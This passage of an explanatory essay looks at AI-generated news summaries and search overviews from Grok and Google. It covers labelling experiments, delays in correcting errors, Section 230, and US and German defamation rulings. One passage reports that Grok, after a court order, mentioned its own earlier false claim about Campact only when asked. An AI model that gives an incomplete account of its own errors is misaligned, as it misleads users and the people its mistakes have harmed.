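Later work mostly confirms that the label has a small effect. *Automated Journalism* (Graefe and Bohlken, 2020) pooled 12 studies of how readers compare automated and human-written news. *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions* (Wang and Huang) reviewed 30 experiments and found that attributing news to a machine slightly lowered its credibility. *Willingness to Read AI-Generated News Is Not Driven by Their Perceived Quality* (2024) reviews earlier research and describes a shift over time from a preference for human-written news to few notable differences.

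Many of these experiments relied on volunteers from online panels, who may not react as the general public does. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a more representative probability sample of British adults. Half of them saw a text labelled as AI-generated, and the other half saw the same text without a label. The label made the text seem less accurate but had limited effects beyond that.

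Labelling a headline as AI-generated can lower readers' trust without improving their judgement. In a 2024 study by Altay and Gilardi, which *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) cites, people were sceptical of headlines labelled as AI-generated even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. They assumed AI had done all the work.

An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a trending module carries 100 stories, of which 95 are true and 5 are false, and that a reader believes 80% of each kind. The reader is right about 77 stories, because they believe 76 true ones and doubt 1 false one. A label then lowers belief to 60% across the board. The reader now believes 57 true stories and doubts 2 false ones, so they are right about only 59. The label has saved them from one falsehood and cost them 19 true stories. (The drop is much larger than the experiments suggest, to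 keep the numbers whole.)

A notice can help readers tell true stories from false ones only if it appears more often on the false ones or prompts readers to check. X puts the same notice on every story. It could instead mark the stories for which its software found no report outside X, which would at least give readers some information about that story.

"Grok can make mistakes" also differs from "AI wrote this" because it warns of errors as well as naming the author, so the experiments on authorship can't settle how well it works. They measured how credible, accurate or well written people thought a text was. A test of X's notice would have to measure how many false stories people caught.

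### Corrections

A wire service can correct its own story but not the copies its subscribers have published, so false versions of AP's Netflix story stayed online after AP corrected it. Still, anyone who finds a published correction learns what was wrong in the earlier version.

Trending lists usually remove a false story without publishing a correction. Facebook's reviewers removed the Megyn Kelly topic after it had been up overnight, and people who had seen it on Sunday evening would have had to learn about the mistake elsewhere.

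AI-written answers are harder to correct because the software may write a new one for each search. The best-documented examples come from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. In January 2026, a search for a Munich publisher's name and the German word for "scam" returned an overview that began by confirming the suspicion. The text went on to say that the publisher lured customers into unwanted subscriptions and sent bills after phone calls that never took place. The software had confused the publisher with other companies.

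In LG München I (2026), a case before the regional court in Munich, the publisher's lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February to complain about the overview. Google replied that day that it couldn't handle complaints at that e-mail address and pointed them to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February a search still produced much the same text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The overview eventually changed, and the new version included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

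The replacement was a good correction for anyone who searched again, but a customer who had searched in January and decided not to buy a magazine would not have seen the correction.

Even a corrected answer can go wrong again. James Keene, an American author, helped the FBI gather evidence against a suspected serial killer in prison, as dramatised in the television series *Black Bird*. According to his lawsuit, Google's AI overviews said in May and June 2025 that he was serving a life sentence, in one version for murdering three women. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) reports that he complained three times and that Google allegedly apologised each time and blamed its AI. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that he amended the suit in October 2026 to allege that false overviews had continued until at least late September, including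 one in June 2026 that repeated the life-sentence claim almost word for word. Keene has not yet had to prove these allegations.

Grok's public replies are easier to trace because each one is a post with its own web address. On 6 August 2025, Grok wrote in a reply to a user on X that Campact, a German campaign group, got a large share of its money from the federal government. Campact denies receiving any state money. The post was still online on 23 September, when a Hamburg court ruled on it.

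The table lists how long some false items lasted.

| False item | Time online | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Times report of the 1925 earthquake | About 20 minutes | The newspaper retracted it and explained the error |
| YouTube's top trending video about a Parkland survivor | More than 2 hours after a reporter pointed it out | YouTube removed it |
| Megyn Kelly topic on Facebook | Overnight | Reviewers removed it |
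| Klay Thompson story on X | At least until the next day | Unknown |
| Google overview about the Munich publisher | At least 3 weeks | A different overview replaced it |
| Grok's reply about Campact | At least 48 days | A court banned the claim |
| Google overviews about Keene | 16 months, on and off, by his account | The lawsuit continues |

The last three became lawsuits partly because they lasted so long, so they are not typical. They also had far fewer readers per day than a trending story, so fewer people could have reported the mistake.

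In most of the cases about AI-written answers, it was the victim who noticed the false claim, sometimes only indirectly. Customers of Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, canceled contracts in late 2024. According to the company's complaint, some of them said they had learned from Google that it had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that there had been no such lawsuit.

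Trending stories have an advantage here. Many people see the same text, so errors come to light faster, and X can delete or rewrite the story in one place, as it did with the Kyoto summary in 2025. But most people read a trending story early. As an illustration, suppose that the rate at which people read it halves every hour. Then

share of readers reached before a correction = 1 − 0.5^t

where t is the number of hours until the correction. A correction after 20 minutes comes too late for 21% of the story's eventual readers, one after two hours for 75%, and one after a night for nearly everyone. From then on, only a message to the people who had already opened the story would do much good. X's notice warns that a story may change, which does not help a person who read the first version and never came back.

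Community Notes are unlikely to protect readers from a false trending story. Wack and Warren's figures show that notes are rare and slow to appear. Notes also attach to users' posts, so a note under a post that accompanies a trending story would not change Grok's headline. How often notes have led X to fix a story is unknown.

### Hosting a post and writing a summary

In the United States, an online service is generally not liable for what its users write. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act stops courts from treating a service as the publisher or speaker of "any information provided by another information content provider". *Are AI Overviews Creating New Risk of Libel for Search Engines?* (Nagel-Bennett, 2024) gives the example of a search that leads to a libellous blog post. The victim can sue the blogger, but not Google for providing the link. X has the same protection when a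 user posts a false claim about someone.

It is much less clear that Section 230 covers text written by the platform's own model. Business Law Today's *Beyond the Search Bar* (2024) warned that AI search engines might count as "information content providers" and so face more liability than older search engines. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) considers AI overviews a simpler case than social media feeds. An overview consists of the platform's own words, whereas people have argued for years about whether choosing and ranking other people's posts makes a platform a publisher.

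A trending story could still be a difficult case. If thousands of users post a false accusation and Grok summarises it faithfully, X could argue that the users provided the information and Grok only shortened it. The argument is weaker if Grok dropped the attribution, and it fails for details that no user posted, including most of those in the story about Thompson's vandalism. The law may therefore offer the least protection when Grok faithfully summarises a false accusation, which is also the error that better models are least able to fix.

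### Lawsuits in the United States

Nobody seems to have won damages in these cases yet, but two courts allowed suits against Google to go ahead in the summer of 2026. Both courts were ruling on motions to dismiss, where a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google over 22 statements by its AI products, including false accusations of rape and a false criminal record. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the case. For the purposes of its motion, Google accepted that an AI's output can be defamatory, and it did not rely on Section 230. Its lawyers may have doubted that the defence would work, or they may be saving it for later. The ruling therefore leaves open whether Section 230 protects Google from such claims.

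Google argued that Starbuck hadn't shown who saw the statements. His best evidence was the chatbot's own statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 people. Google objected that he was asking the court to trust a machine he accused of lying. Adams held that the number could be correct, which was enough for the claim to survive at that stage. A person suing over a trending story would have less trouble showing that others saw it, since X displays the story to the public.

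A plaintiff's fame would be a bigger obstacle to a defamation suit. American public figures must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If the defendant is a company, the plaintiff must prove this about the people responsible for the publication. That is hard when software publishes a story that no employee has read, because there may be no one who knew or suspected it was false. Many people in trending stories are public figures, so American law gives X little reason to have an employee read each story before it is published.

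Adams noted that refusing to retract after a complaint can be evidence of malice, and Starbuck says he had warned Google's lawyers before the 22 statements appeared. The malice rule therefore puts more pressure on companies to answer complaints than to check stories before publication.

Starbuck had earlier sued Meta, Facebook's owner, because its chatbot falsely placed him at the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He later dropped that case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), so the court never ruled on whether Meta was liable.

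In Keene's case, Google relied on its notice that overviews "may include mistakes" and on the link to Wikipedia, where readers could have found the truth. Judge Thomas Durkin set the notice aside because the two sides disagreed about whether it had appeared. Keene's lawyers saw no notice when they ran test searches. As for the link, Durkin thought that a citation makes people more likely to believe a summary and less likely to look further. He allowed the suit to proceed over three of the four overviews. The fourth said that Keene had been convicted of drug trafficking, and Keene had pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997.

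A clear warning can work as a defence. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in 2025, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal document and got a false account of it. He had seen several warnings, knew from experience that the chatbot made things up, and had received answers saying it couldn't do the task. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the answer as fact.

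Durkin distinguished that journalist from an ordinary person using Google, who wants facts and hasn't asked for AI work. People who open a list of news stories are even less like the journalist, because they haven't asked a question. But X has written the warning into the story's data, and if X can show that every reader saw the warning, its defence would be stronger than Google's was.

Wolf River's case may test the question of damages. The company told Google that the false statements had cost it $24.7 million in 2024. That figure is the company's own estimate, but a court can check losses from cancelled contracts. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that Google had waited too long to move the case out of state court, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

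### The German rulings on Grok and Google

German courts have gone further, although the rulings are not final. In the Campact case (LG Hamburg, 2025), Hamburg's regional court ordered xAI to stop repeating the claim about state money or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The judges held that xAI had made the statement its own by presenting it on the Grok account. They also rejected the idea that users discount what an AI writes, reasoning that people would give Grok's answers extra weight because Grok describes them as based on facts.

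The labeling experiments support half of that reasoning. They suggest that people still largely believe a text after learning that a machine wrote it, but not that knowing this makes them believe it more.

xAI had a chance to respond before the order and offered no evidence that the claim was true. heise's *LG Hamburg* points out that this was an interim order, which xAI could challenge, and that the main proceedings were still open. When heise tested Grok afterwards, it correctly answered that taxes don't fund Campact and added that false claims about this were circulating. It mentioned its own false claim only when asked.

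The Munich court decided the publisher's case on 28 May 2026, and its reasoning could apply to trending stories with few changes. German law treats an ordinary search engine as an indirect contributor to whatever harm a linked page does. The operator has to act only after somebody reports an obvious violation. The judges held Google directly responsible for the overview for several reasons:

- The software had answered the question in its own words and under its own headings.
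- The overview made claims that none of the linked pages contained.
- Google could have compared the overview with those pages without contacting anyone.
- People can use a search engine perfectly well without AI summaries, so the special protection for search engines was unnecessary.
- If Google weren't responsible, the publisher might have had nobody to sue, since no website had made the false claims.

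The first and fourth points fit Grok's stories well, because Facebook and Twitter both ran trending lists without written summaries. The second and fifth fit only when Grok adds something of its own. If Grok accurately repeats a user's lie, the user has made the claim, and the victim can sue that user if anyone can identify them. The third point shows that checking stories against their sources would achieve little for X, because the sources are the posts themselves.

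Google also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, where a headline that makes sense by itself can be unlawful even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the headline. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees the Munich ruling as part of a trend. A Frankfurt court accepted in 2025 that Google could in principle be liable for AI overviews under competition law, and a higher court in Hamm reached a similar result in May 2026. The Hamm case can still go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, whose decision could change the direction of these rulings. Google also told reporters it would appeal the Munich ruling, according to Connor (2026), in *German court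 holds Google liable for fake AI answers*.

The European Union's AI Act played almost no part in the Munich case, which the judges decided under much older German rules on reputation. They found that the parts of the Act already in force only let people complain to a regulator and did not change their other legal remedies.

### The case for the platforms

Google's strongest argument is probably that most overviews are accurate and useful, and that no company can write millions of summaries without some mistakes. Google warned the Munich court that liability could make AI in search impossible, but the court found that Google hadn't backed this up. An injunction against one false claim is also a modest burden. The court refused some of the publisher's requests and made Google pay 80% of the costs.

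The need for speed is a stronger argument against liability for trending stories than for search results. If a dam has burst, a warning at 8:00 is far more useful than one at 8:30, and a platform that fears lawsuits may wait until 8:30. That risk is smaller than it sounds, because defamation law protects reputations. A platform would rarely be liable for a mistaken flood warning, but it could well be liable for a false report that a named engineer had ignored cracks in the dam.

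User feedback can correct a story that many people see if someone at the company reads the feedback and can act on it. The Munich publisher used the form that Google recommended and got a request for more information three weeks later, which would be far too slow for a trending story.

### Which protections have evidence behind them?

Fast correction has the best record, mostly because of the Los Angeles Times, which retracted its earthquake report in 20 minutes. Its editors could recognise the mistake and take the story down. X could do the same fairly cheaply by having a few people watch the most-read stories, and it could go further than a newspaper by notifying everyone who had opened a false one. No platform in these cases is known to have sent such notices.

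There is decent evidence that labels make readers slightly less trusting, but that could be harmful if most stories are true. An experiment could show people a mix of true and false trending stories, with X's notice on half of the screens, and compare how often they believed each kind. The notice would be useful if it reduced belief in the false stories more than belief in the true ones.

Legal pressure has changed what companies' software tells people. The overview about the Munich publisher improved after the publisher's lawyers wrote, and Grok gave the right answer about Campact after the court's order. Keene's experience, if he is telling the truth, suggests that such improvements may not last. These cases concern harm to a particular person or organisation. The false headline about missiles hitting Tel Aviv named no one who could easily have sued over it, and these rulings would not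 help a resident of Port Ansel who fled a flood that never came.
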